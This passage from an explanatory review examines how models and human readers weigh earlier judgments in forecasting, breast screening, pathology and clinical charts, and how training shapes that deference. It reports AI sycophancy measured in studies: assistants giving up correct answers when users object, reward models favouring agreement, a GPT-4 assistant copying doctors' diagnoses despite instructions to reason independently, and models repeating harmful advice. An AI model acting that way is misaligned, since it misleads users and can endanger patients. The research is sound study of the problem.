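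The method can still miss many bad labels. If it flagged 50 of 1,000 questions, it would find about 40 bad ones and miss about 28 among the other 950. A model's agreement with a label is also no evidence that the label is right if the model learned it in training. One reward model, a model that scores answers to train other models, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels Land detected, while comparable models agreed with 38%, possibly because it was trained on those labels.

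The reliability of a human label depends partly on whether it marks something as present or absent. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators assigned labels describing speakers, such as "vegetarian", in batches of more than 10,000 examples. They saw a model's labels only after making their own. These included some cases the annotators had missed, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that something didn't look vegetarian. In work like this, people can overlook a label more easily than they can invent one, so a missing label usually deserves less weight than one that somebody added.

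An expert in the same study re-examined examples on which the labels disagreed. Re-examining only these examples saves time but misses errors that the person and the model share. The way researchers settle disagreements can also favour the models. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people reviewed cases in which a dataset's label and two models did not all agree. If the reviewers couldn't reach a consensus, the decision went to a majority of five votes, two of which came from the models under test.

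Some human labels are already influenced by a model's output. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a model's suggestions anchored crowdworkers on a subjective task. When an AI's reading matches a "human" label, it may therefore only be agreeing with another model. Showing annotators a model's labels can still be useful because it saves time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% longer to label texts without them.

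### Forecasts from a crowd

Forecasting lets researchers directly compare showing a model a human judgment with combining the human and model judgments afterwards. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 to predict 31 events from a public forecasting tournament. They then gave each model the median human forecast and let it revise its own. They warned the model in the prompt against giving the crowd too little or too much weight.

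The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Model | Its first forecast | After seeing the human median | Average of its first forecast and the median |
|---|---|---|---|
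| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models' forecasts improved when they saw the crowd's forecast, but averaging each model's initial forecast with the crowd's would have been slightly more accurate. The models revised their forecasts more when the crowd's was further from their own, so they were taking it into account. The advantage of averaging was statistically significant, but the test overstated the certainty of this result by treating three runs on each question as independent.

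Averaging works well partly for a mathematical reason. On any question, the squared error of a 50:50 average equals

(model's squared error + crowd's squared error)/2 − (gap between the forecasts)²/4

The average of the model's and the crowd's forecasts therefore always has a smaller error than is typical of the two, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. It can still be worse than the crowd's forecast alone if the model is much less accurate than the crowd.

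*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) repeated the first half of the comparison with a stronger system. It used 76 questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without news search | 0.116 |
| Model without news search, shown the price | 0.103 |
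| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with news search | 0.085 |
| Model with news search, shown the price | 0.075 |

The model without news gave the price too little weight, since it would have done better by copying the price. The model with news beat the price without being given it and improved further when it was, so it was evidently doing more than copying.

The formula can be used to estimate roughly how a simple average would have scored. The mean of 0.085 and 0.096 is 0.0905. On a different set of markets, the average squared gap between the system's forecasts and the price was 0.052. If the gap was similar here, subtracting a quarter of it, 0.013, gives the simple average a score of about 0.078, close to the 0.075 the system achieved when it was shown the price. Averaging no longer has a clear advantage over showing a capable model the crowd's forecast.

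On a harder set of 1,610 forecasts about 322 events, Alur and colleagues also fitted the weights that would have given the least error. The price scored 0.111 and the system 0.126. The best combination gave the price 67% of the weight and the system 33%, and scored 0.106. As in the ejection fraction example, the less accurate estimate still deserved some weight.

On the 76 easier questions, the price received 14% of the weight, and adding it did not help. But the forecasts in that calculation scored 0.075, the same score as the forecasts the system made after seeing the price. If they were the same forecasts, they already contained most of what the price could add.

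Another experiment used ten independent forecasts by the AI system for each question. A single forecast scored 0.118 and a simple average scored 0.114. A model that read all ten and wrote a final forecast scored 0.117, because it tended to give outliers too much weight. Another version searched for facts that would settle the disagreements and replaced the average only when it was highly confident. It scored 0.1125, slightly better than the average. Reading the other forecasts helped mainly when it led the model to look for new evidence.

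Newer live benchmarks mostly address other questions. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), models trade with real money, which tests whether they can beat the market but doesn't isolate how much the market price changes their estimates. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares models with the market price at the time their training data ended, because later prices include news the models never saw. Since current prices include such news, a model has reason to give them considerable weight, especially if it can't search for the news itself.

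### What carries over to medicine

| Earlier verdict | When the truth becomes known | Whose verdict it is | What they may know that the model doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | When tests run, often within minutes | Usually one person's | How the software is used |
| Paper score | Often never | A few specialists' | The state of the field |
| Data label | When experts relabel the item, if they agree | One person's or a small group's | Often very little |
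| Market price | When the event resolves | Many traders' | Recent news |
| Chart note | After a later test, for some patients | Usually one person's | What the patient looked like and said |

When outcomes are known quickly, an organisation can learn how much weight to give a source. Alur and colleagues could fit their weights of 67% and 33% because they knew how every event had turned out. A hospital could use the same method for diagnoses that later scans confirm, but it would have to fit its own weights and allow for patients who were never scanned because nobody suspected anything.

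The results with crowds are a poor guide to a single clinician's note. A model would have done well to copy a market price, but that is no reason for it to copy one nurse, because a market price combines many traders' judgments and their errors partly cancel out. To average the nurse's judgment with the model's, the hospital would also have to ask the nurse for a probability.

The code experiments are more relevant when an AI can check the disputed fact. A model that correctly calculates a drug dose and then adopts a doctor's wrong figure makes the same mistake as one that counts 200 records and then fails the work. The experiments are less relevant to a nurse's impression of a patient, which a medical AI usually can't check.

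The evidence is weakest on how models respond to real opinions. Brown and colleagues wrote their reviewer's notes to contradict the model, and Preiss and Yang supplied scores that were correct by definition. Neither study shows how a model responds to a normal mixture of good and bad reviews from people it works with. The direct comparison between showing a model an opinion and averaging that opinion with the model's answer afterwards used 31 questions and two models from 2023. There appears to be no equivalent test with clinicians' probabilities.

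## Reading the evidence before seeing the earlier opinion

Blinded reading means judging a case without seeing what the earlier reader concluded, so that the earlier opinion can't anchor the new one. But hiding that opinion permanently would waste whatever the earlier reader knew, so a fuller procedure is to hide it only at first.

1. The second reader studies the evidence without the earlier opinion, so a mistake in that opinion can't steer the search.
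2. The reader records a conclusion, a probability and the main reasons. Without a record, the reader might revise a first impression without noticing, and nobody could measure how far the opinion moved them.
3. The reader then sees the earlier opinion, along with its author, its time and any observations behind it. This recovers the private evidence that blinding would otherwise throw away.
4. The reader reconciles the two views and gives a reason for any change. This guards against both copying the opinion and discarding it.
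5. If the two readers still disagree, an arbiter decides, so that the more senior or more stubborn reader doesn't win by default.

None of these steps catches a mistake that both readers make independently.

In the opening case, an AI that reads the chart without the triage line might put the odds of a clot against heart failure at 6 to 1. It then reads the triage line, "likely heart failure". Suppose nurses at this hospital write that three times as often for patients with worsening heart failure as for patients with a clot. The odds fall to 2 to 1, so a clot is still more likely, and the doctor can see how much the note changed the answer. If the nurse relied partly on the pulse and oxygen readings, which the AI has already counted, the odds should fall by less.

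### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists have a similar procedure, called linear sequential unmasking. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, an official review found that circular reasoning had played a part. This happens when examiners use the suspect's print to decide what they can see in the mark from the crime scene. The FBI's laboratory then put more emphasis on working in one direction, from the evidence to the suspect.

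*Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* describes a test modelled on real casework. Examiners first saw only the mark from the scene. They annotated its features and recorded whether it was clear enough to use before they saw the print to compare it with.

*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the procedure, which ranks each piece of information by its relevance, its objectivity and how strongly it could bias the examiner. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the questioned document before seeing any of the suspect's writing. An AI could likewise read a chart's measurements first, then observations such as swollen legs, and finally the conclusions.

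There is good evidence that forensic examiners need some protection from contextual bias. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. It also describes fingerprint examiners who tended to abandon a match they had made earlier after hearing that someone else had made a mistaken match. These results show that context influences examiners, but they don't show that sequential unmasking makes examiners more accurate.

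### Hiding the first decision in breast screening

The largest comparisons of blinded and unblinded readers come from breast screening. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* covers 1,119,191 women in England. Two readers assessed each woman's mammograms, and arbiters settled disagreements about whether to recall her for more tests. For about a third of the women, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second.

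When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her an estimated 74.7% of the time if they could see the first reader's decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had cleared her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way. Second readers seem to have copied some recalls, but there is no sign that they copied clearances.

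Over 87,487 screens, a Dutch screening programme alternated each month between hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader and showing it. The programme referred every woman whom either reader wanted to recall, without arbitration.

| | England, hidden | England, visible | Netherlands, hidden | Netherlands, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.96% | 4.16% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
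| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% | 83% | 76% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% | 22% | 23% |

Blinding reduced recalls in England and increased them in the Netherlands, probably because the two programmes handled disagreements differently. Suppose the first reader wrongly recalls a healthy woman. In England, a second reader who copies the recall usually sends her straight for tests, while one who disagrees sends her mammogram to an arbiter, who may clear her. Blinding therefore prevents some false alarms, and specificity rose from 96.7% to 96.9%. In the Dutch programme, she went for tests whatever the second reader thought. There, a blinded reader's extra suspicions led to more detected cancers and more false alarms.

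The Dutch figures also suggest that readers who saw a clearance sometimes dropped a suspicion of their own, which English readers didn't appear to do. This may be because a suspicion held by one reader only takes up an arbiter's time in England, while in the Netherlands it sent the woman to hospital.

The English comparison was not randomised, and most centres used only one of the two methods. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was going to read blind, by 0.26 percentage points. Copying can't explain that difference because first readers decide before second readers do, so differences between centres may explain part of the result. However, the six centres that used both methods showed a similar reduction in recalls. The Dutch comparison is fairer because the same programme switched back and forth between methods. Its difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be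 due to chance, but its difference in cancers found per 1,000 women could be.

A second reader finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, also from the south of the Netherlands, reports that adding a blinded second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. That is about seven or eight extra recalls for each extra cancer.

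A hospital that adds a blinded AI reader has to decide what to do when the AI and the human reader disagree. If every disagreement leads to a scan, the AI will probably find more disease and cause more unnecessary scans. If disagreements go to an arbiter, the result depends on how well the arbiter judges them.

Researchers can't fully answer that question from past records. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated a service in which an AI replaced the second reader on 275,900 mammograms. When the AI disagreed with the first reader, the researchers used the original arbiter's decision if there was one. Otherwise they used the original second reader's decision, which in those cases matched the first reader's. The simulated AI could therefore never overturn a decision that both readers had agreed on without arbitration, even if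 both had missed a cancer that it detected. The second readers could also look at the first reader's opinion, so some of their agreement may have been copying.

### Why equal accuracy can hide a weaker check

In Kerr and colleagues' comparison using 100 skin biopsies, blinding made almost no difference to accuracy. The combined diagnoses of three readers were right 69.2% of the time with blinding and 69.9% without it, compared with 65.3% for single readers.

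An earlier diagnosis gives a reader information that can improve their own answer. Seeing it also makes the readers' errors more alike, so a majority vote corrects fewer of them. These two effects can cancel out. If the second and third readers always copied the first, they would all agree on every biopsy, but the group's accuracy would stay at 65.3%.

The percentages that Kerr and colleagues report imply roughly the following numbers for 1,000 biopsies.

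| | Blinded readers | Readers who saw earlier diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 499 | 598 |
| Combined diagnosis is wrong | 308 | 301 |
| Wrong, and all three agree | 59 | 90 |
| Wrong, and at least one disagrees | 249 | 211 |
| Chance that a unanimous diagnosis is wrong | 12% | 15% |

If a hospital sent every disagreement to a panel that always found the right answer, 59 errors would remain with blinded readers and 90 with unblinded ones. The unblinded groups weren't less accurate before the panel met, but their disagreements exposed fewer of their errors. Blinding the readers would require about 99 more panel reviews.

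Unblinded third readers were also more confident when they agreed with both earlier readers, by 0.56 points on a six-point scale. This is a sizeable difference, since most ratings fell between 4 and 6. Some of the extra confidence is reasonable, because easy biopsies produce both agreement and confidence. But confidence based on two earlier opinions is too high if the second reader was partly following the first. Kerr and colleagues suggest an initial blinded review, followed by a discussion if the doctors disagree.

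It is hard to measure how much agreement comes from copying. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tried to do this for clinicians who reviewed an AI's assessments of patients' medicines. The clinicians judged the AI right 95.7% of the time. The researchers ran the AI ten times per patient, treated how consistent its answers were as a ceiling on its accuracy, and counted any agreement above that ceiling as anchoring on the AI's assessments.

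However, an AI that is right 90% of the time on every patient, with random errors on a yes-or-no question, gives the same answer twice only 82% of the time. Clinicians could therefore be right to agree with it more often than it gives the same answer twice. It is more reliable to compare how often two readers agree when one can see the other's opinion with how often they agree when neither can.

### A trial with the AI first or second

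A randomised trial made that comparison possible for an AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested two ways for doctors to work with a customised GPT-4. In one arm, 27 doctors gave the AI a written case and saw its analysis before they answered. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, using ordinary resources such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its reply and could revise their answers.

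The doctors worked through up to six cases in an hour. Graders who didn't know which arm an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final choice and the next steps.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| Doctors who answered first, after seeing the AI's reply | 82% |
| The same doctors, before seeing the AI's reply | 75% |
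| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two arms could easily be chance, since the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, which is less likely to be chance. The 75% comes from the second arm's initial answers, not from a separate randomised group, so some of the improvement after the AI's reply may have come from having a second attempt.

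The AI had instructions to complete an independent analysis before considering the doctor's answers. The researchers noticed that it didn't seem to be doing so, and compared 29 cases from each arm. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the doctor's answers. When it had received only the case, its list included all three diagnoses from a doctor in the other arm in 3% of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

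This was an exploratory check on two of the six cases, but a difference of 14 cases against 1 is hard to attribute to chance. It shows that a doctor in the second arm couldn't treat the AI's agreement as independent support. It doesn't show that the AI's lists got worse, because the AI presumably should have included some of the doctors' diagnoses.

Neither arm kept both parties independent, because whichever of the AI and the doctor went second saw the other's view before forming their own. Software could fix this by withholding the doctor's recorded answers from the AI until the AI has finished, then showing each the other's view.

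A person who records a view can still be swayed by an opinion they see later. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without an AI's help. In their final estimates, they gave a weight of 0.55 to their own independent estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. They moved toward the AI's estimate whether doing so would make their answer better or worse, and they moved further under time pressure. A weight of 0.44 could be sensible if the AI was about as accurate as the pathologists. Recording the independent estimate is useful because an arbiter can still see it after the person has changed their mind.

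It also helps to reveal who gave the earlier opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists mammograms marked by either an AI or a colleague. The radiologists corrected first-reader errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the marks came from the AI or a colleague, and in 13.6% when they didn't. The odds that they overturned a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI, but many of the AI's errors were false alarms, which may have been easier to recognise. The radiologists always saw the marks, so the experiment didn't test whether hiding them would have worked better.

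### Running the procedure with a model

To blind a model to an earlier opinion, the software has to leave that opinion out of the call. Telling the model to analyse the evidence first isn't enough. The model processes the whole input before it writes its first word, so the opinion can influence even the part of the answer that it labels independent. The models that Lopez and colleagues tested moved towards a clinician's list despite a similar instruction, and in Zeng and Zhang's experiment, asking for the current evidence first barely reduced the influence.

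*System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) describes an early version in which Llama 2 rewrites the user's text to leave out their opinions, then answers from the rewritten text alone in a second call. This works when the user's opinion has no value as evidence, but a clinical assistant should bring the opinion back afterwards.

For the opening case, software could first remove the nurse's line, "likely heart failure", from the chart and store it with the nurse's job title and the time. It would then send the remaining text to the model in a new conversation and request probabilities, the findings behind them and any missing information that could change the answer. After saving the reply, it would send the model the full chart, the first answer and the nurse's line in a separate call, and request revised probabilities and an explanation of what the line adds. If the model's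 and the nurse's assessments still conflicted and the difference affected treatment, the software would alert a doctor and show both.

In the second call, a model may keep its earlier answer too readily when that answer is visible, as Gemma did in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. Gemma wasn't copying blindly, since it changed the visible answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers replaced its own answer with a wrong one in a simple test about odd and even numbers.

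Gemma stopped preferring the visible answer when the researchers attributed that answer to another model, so the second call could present the blinded answer as a separate reader's. But the model might then give the blinded answer too little weight when the nurse disagrees, so both ways of presenting it would need testing on medical charts.

The hospital can also skip the second call if it has a reasonable estimate of how informative its nurses' notes are. Ordinary software can combine that estimate with the model's blinded probability, as in the calculation that reduced the odds from 6:1 to 2:1. The model never sees the note, so it can't give the note too much weight, but it also misses anything unusual the nurse mentions. When the note gives reasons as well as a conclusion, a second call is likely to make better use of them.

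No published trial appears to have tested the whole procedure with a current model and real clinicians' notes. The case for it rests on the experiments with human readers and on evidence that models follow opinions in their inputs.

### Removing conclusions without removing evidence

A fingerprint examiner can put the suspect's print away while studying the one from the scene, but a medical chart often mixes conclusions with the evidence. The triage line naming heart failure is easy to delete, but "Start furosemide" implies the same diagnosis, and the D-dimer order shows that somebody suspected a clot. "Swollen legs, consistent with heart failure" combines a finding with a conclusion.

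A workable rule is to hide only conclusions about the question the model has to answer. The software should hide the judgment that heart failure explains the patient's symptoms today. It should still show the patient's long history of heart failure, which is also a conclusion that doctors once reached, because it is well established and the model needs it.

Deleting the name of the diagnosis from a case text is not enough to hide it. *VeriDx* (2026) uses a model to check whether the text directly states the confirmed diagnosis, and removes the phrase if it does. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) applied a similar filter to summaries of emergency cases. The filter rejected 34.6% of the summaries for stating the diagnosis, but 46.9% of those that passed contained a word associated with it.

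Zhu and colleagues then tested how much a text reveals about the diagnosis after diagnosis terms are deleted. Four models read different texts about the same 1,053 patients and chose among 50 groups of diagnoses. They were right 25.4% of the time with the triage record and earlier medical history, and 45.3% of the time with the history from the discharge summary, which doctors write after making the diagnosis. Deleting these terms from both kinds of text lowered accuracy by a few points but left the gap at about 20 points.

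Two of the words that most helped a simple text classifier were "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding), which pointed to bleeding in the gut, and "flatus", which pointed to a blocked bowel. A patient may have reported these symptoms on arrival, or a doctor who already knew the diagnosis may have picked them out as important. The records contain no full history written at the bedside, so the gap is only an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

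Redacting a chart is difficult because the same sentence can both report a real symptom and reflect the doctor's conclusion. If the software keeps the sentence, the model sees some of the doctor's judgment, but removing it takes away evidence. A triage note should reveal less of that judgment than a discharge summary, since the nurse writes it before anyone knows the diagnosis.

Redaction can create a new clue. When Zhu and colleagues replaced diagnosis terms in the summaries with a placeholder, the classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%. Deleting the terms without a placeholder avoided this.

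A model can also rewrite the text instead of cutting words from it. *Same Illness, Different Voice* found that having a model restate a patient's account in clinical language before reasoning about it halved the loss of accuracy caused by the patient's wording. The same model did the restating and the reasoning, so a model that is easily influenced by a text may still be able to clean it up. But the experiment tested the influence of a patient's style, not of a diagnosis already in the text. A model rewriting a chart that says "likely heart failure" has read that diagnosis, and may keep details that fit it, such as swollen legs, while dropping others, such as a recent hip operation.

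Where the record allows it, selecting information by its source and time is safer than asking a model which sentences matter. Software can take the pulse, oxygen level, blood results and operations directly from their own fields. This still loses observations that exist only in free text, and it doesn't work if the only evidence is somebody's interpretation. For example, if the AI has a radiologist's report but not the image, removing the report's conclusions may leave nothing to read.

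A hospital can test how much its redaction lowers a model's accuracy. For *CLExEval* (2026), clinicians prepared five versions of each of 40 cases, starting with the full text. They then removed the name of the diagnosis, the strongest clue, the two strongest clues and finally most of the specific detail. Running a model on a similar series would show where its accuracy starts to fall. It wouldn't show whether the model had lost a leaked answer or legitimate evidence, so a clinician would still have to check what the redaction software had removed.

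Mistakes in redaction do less harm when a second call shows the model the full chart than when the model answers only from the redacted text. If the software accidentally removes the mention of the swollen legs, the blinded answer will be worse, but the model can take the swelling into account in the second call.

### The cost of reading twice

Reading the chart once without conclusions and once with them roughly doubles the model's work, and using a model to redact adds a third call. The last call can be shorter if it contains only the blinded answer, the removed passages and the findings they concern, but then the model can't check the chart for details it overlooked the first time.

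The expense of two or three model calls is small compared with the harm of missing a lung clot, but it is harder to justify for thousands of routine labels. The software could then limit blind readings to cases where an error would be serious, or to a random sample used to measure how often the model follows an earlier opinion. Resolving disagreements will often cost more than the computing, because each one takes a qualified person's time.

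A patient who wants a second opinion can use a simple version without special software. In Freethink's *Second opinions in the age of ChatGPT*, Adam Rodman, a physician who worked on Everett and colleagues' trial, said that patients should give a model as much objective data as possible but might leave out their doctor's assessment, because it could sway the answer. The patient can add the assessment after the model has replied. The model may then give too much weight to its own first answer, so it makes sense to ask which of the doctor's observations were missing from the first message.

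## How prompts and training change the weight

How much weight a model gives to human judgments depends largely on its training. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then turn this base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. Both stages can teach the model to follow people's judgments.

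### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree with its users.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, looked for this preference in publicly available reward models. They took many questions in which a user stated a false belief and, for each one, generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from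 more answers made the final one more likely to agree with the user on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less likely where it scored correction higher.

Their mathematics shows how training can amplify a small preference for agreement. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer has one score and every correcting answer has another. Training then multiplies the odds that the model agrees by e^(βd), where d is the difference between the scores and β is the strength of the training. If the model agrees 20% of the time at first and βd is 1, the odds rise from 1:4 to 2.7:4, so it ends up agreeing 40% of the time. This factor depends on how much the raters like agreement, whereas the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies odds depends on how often the person is right.

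Approval is probably not the main reason that models follow a note in a chart, though. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues compared 13 versions of small open models, from base models to finished assistants. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it shifted the model's log-odds. Every base model already moved towards such claims, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was almost always wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two claims, the claim that moved the base model more also moved the finished assistant more.

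Later training had a much larger effect on how models responded to objections. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, the base models mostly kept their answer, while the assistants gave theirs up more often. Training for approval may not be the only cause. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only on example conversations gave way most often, and training on preferences then made this less frequent. In the OLMo 2 family, each further stage of training made it more frequent.

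Later training also increased the models' confidence in their own answers. The typical log-odds gap between a model's first and second choices grew by a factor of about two to twenty. A claim in the prompt could therefore shift the log-odds of an assistant and its base model equally but change fewer of the assistant's answers. The assistant would then have a higher resistance rate and a lower correction rate without being any better at judging sources.

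Some of the apparent deference occurred simply because an answer was mentioned. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" is not an endorsement of B, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. The words "heart failure" in a chart might likewise influence a model even if nobody offered them as a diagnosis. However, most of the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all of them answered with a single letter, so a large model that reasons first may behave differently.

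### Conclusions that predict the label

Medical records give a model another reason to rely on written conclusions. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the rest of a document, and the rest of a chart usually agrees with the diagnosis near the top. Steinkamp and colleagues found that half of the words in the notes they analysed duplicated earlier text. Repeating the earlier diagnosis is often the best way to predict the next words, even if the blood results point to a different illness.

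Training on labelled records can have the same effect. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict the final diagnosis, and the triage line is right for 80% of patients while the model can get 70% right from the test results. The model can improve its score fastest by learning to read the triage line. The labels may also make that line look more reliable than it is. If the line is wrong for 20 patients in 100 and doctors record the same wrong diagnosis for 10 of those 20, the line will match the label 90 times in 100.

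The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Restrepo and colleagues' models predicted the labels on chest X-rays as well from text alone as from text and image together, and those labels came from radiologists' reports. This shows that a written opinion can predict a label well enough to make the image almost unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the models learned to rely on text for this reason. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve training one copy of a model on charts with their written conclusions and another on the same charts without them.

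### Prompts that lower the clinician's apparent reliability

A hospital usually can't retrain a commercial model, but it can change what it sends to the model. Earlier examples include separate blind calls, Zeng and Zhang's checks against new measurements, and Dietrich's warnings about misleading cues. Lopez and colleagues changed how they presented the clinician to the model. One prompt put a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's words. Another told the model that the clinician was inexperienced, and a third did both.

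They tested these prompts on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Without the prompts, the mistaken clinician's list made GPT-5 include the right diagnosis about 10 percentage points less often, and the other two models about 3 points less often. All three prompts removed the loss for GPT-5 and Gemini. With the statement of uncertainty, Claude included the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time, slightly more than its 70.5% with no clinician.

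The prompts also preserved the benefit of an expert's list. By contrast, when Brown and colleagues told their model not to defer, it started rejecting correct opinions as well as wrong ones. But the measure used to test the prompts was lenient, because a model could doubt the expert and still include the expert's diagnosis among its three to seven suggestions. On the stricter measure of whether the right diagnosis came first, the prompts raised Claude's score from 35.9% to between 40.3% and 43.0% when the clinician was mistaken, but did little or nothing for GPT-5 and Gemini.

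With the prompts, models also became much less likely to keep repeating harmful advice. On average, the share of moderately harmful suggestions that a model repeated in more than half of its answers fell from 24.2% to 1.2%, and the share of severely harmful ones fell from 7.7% to 0.5%. The prompts were less reliable against the most dangerous advice. GPT-5 repeated 11 of the 27 potentially fatal suggestions at least once without the prompts, and between 10 and 14 with them.

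### Whether to call an expert inexperienced

Falsely telling a model that a consultant is a novice helps if the model gives everyone's opinion too much weight, but harms a model that already weighs opinions correctly. Suppose a consultant's positive opinion has a likelihood ratio of 8, while a novice's would have a ratio of 2. In the earlier worked example, the consultant's opinion should raise the AI's estimate from 2% to 14%. With the false label, a well-calibrated AI would raise it only to about 4%. A hospital that upgraded to a better model could therefore get worse answers from the same prompt.

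Some models also respond badly to a low rank. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 became less accurate when a medical student gave it the correct answer. A false label could also affect the rest of the reply, for instance by making the model explain basic facts to a specialist. Doctors who read the reply may not know that the hospital told the model to discount their opinions.

There is some case for the label as a stopgap, since Lopez and colleagues found that it didn't reduce the benefit from expert lists. But a true statement could serve the same purpose. Lopez and colleagues recommend that software ask clinicians how certain they are and pass the answer to the model. A hospital could also state when the note was written and which results had arrived by then. The experiment doesn't show how well such statements would work, because it added the same doubt to good and bad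 opinions.

Accurate labels help only if the model responds to them in proportion. Guo and colleagues gave two models stated accuracy rates for sources, and both moved further towards a source labelled as right 1% of the time than towards one labelled as right 5% of the time. A hospital would have to test how its own model responds to such labels before relying on them.

### Keeping only repeated recommendations

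As a second remedy, Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the answers. On average across the 21 configurations, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%.

The filter works because most harmful suggestions appear only occasionally. If a model makes a suggestion in a fifth of its answers, and the answers are independent, the suggestion has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 20 answers but less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in more than half of them. A suggestion that the model makes in 70% of its answers would pass the filter about 95% of the time.

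The drop from 32.1% overstates the benefit to a doctor who would otherwise ask the model once. That figure counts any suggestion that appears in at least one of the 20 answers, so a single answer would contain fewer. The filter also discarded 20.5% of the expert's helpful next steps and kept 73.1%. Losing a fifth of the good advice may be acceptable if the doctor has other sources, but it could be dangerous if a lost step was the test that would have found the disease.

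Repetition can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently. Ten of the 21 configurations had no potentially fatal suggestions left after filtering, but GPT-4o still had 29.6% of them and Llama 3.3 70B had 33.3%. All 20 answers come from the same model reading the same misleading note, so their agreement is weak evidence that the advice is sound.

### Training a model to defer by the right amount

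Lopez and colleagues think a more effective remedy will require changes in training. A developer could try to teach a model partial deference as follows.

1. Collect cases with outcomes that don't depend on the earlier opinion, such as a diagnosis confirmed by a later scan. Otherwise the model will learn to repeat mistakes that passed from the note into the label.
2. Prepare versions of the cases with a right opinion, a wrong opinion and no opinion. The wrong opinions should be mistakes that people really make, and the versions without an opinion keep the model practised at reading the evidence itself.
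3. Show right and wrong opinions at realistic rates. If notes at the hospital are right 80% of the time, about 80% of the notes in training should be right.
4. Vary how reliable the authors are, and include the clues that a real chart would contain, such as the author's job, the time and what the author had examined. The model can then learn which clues go with accurate opinions.
5. Ask the model for a probability, score it against the outcome and adjust the model to improve its score.
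6. Test the model on new cases, authors and hospitals, and report its correction and resistance rates together.

The rates of right and wrong notes in the third step strongly affect what the model learns. Suppose the developer shows every case once with a right note and once with a wrong one. Notes in training are then right half the time, and on yes-or-no questions the best strategy is to ignore them. If every note in training is wrong, the best strategy is to give the opposite of the note's answer. A model that learned to do this would be wrong in 80% of cases at a hospital where notes are right 80% of the time.

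### Why the score should use probabilities

Suppose a model is right on 70% of yes-or-no cases and a note is right on 80%, with independent errors. In 100 cases, the model and the note agree on 62, and their shared answer is right on 56 of those, or 90%. They disagree on the other 38, and the note is right on 24 of those, or 63%.

A model that combines the two opinions correctly will give the same answers as one that just copies the note, because the note is more likely to be right when they disagree. The difference is in its confidence, which should be 90% when the two opinions agree and 63% when they don't.

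| Strategy | Accuracy | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the model's reading with the note | 80% | 0.143 |
| Copy the note with 80% confidence | 80% | 0.16 |
| Ignore the note, with 70% confidence | 70% | 0.21 |

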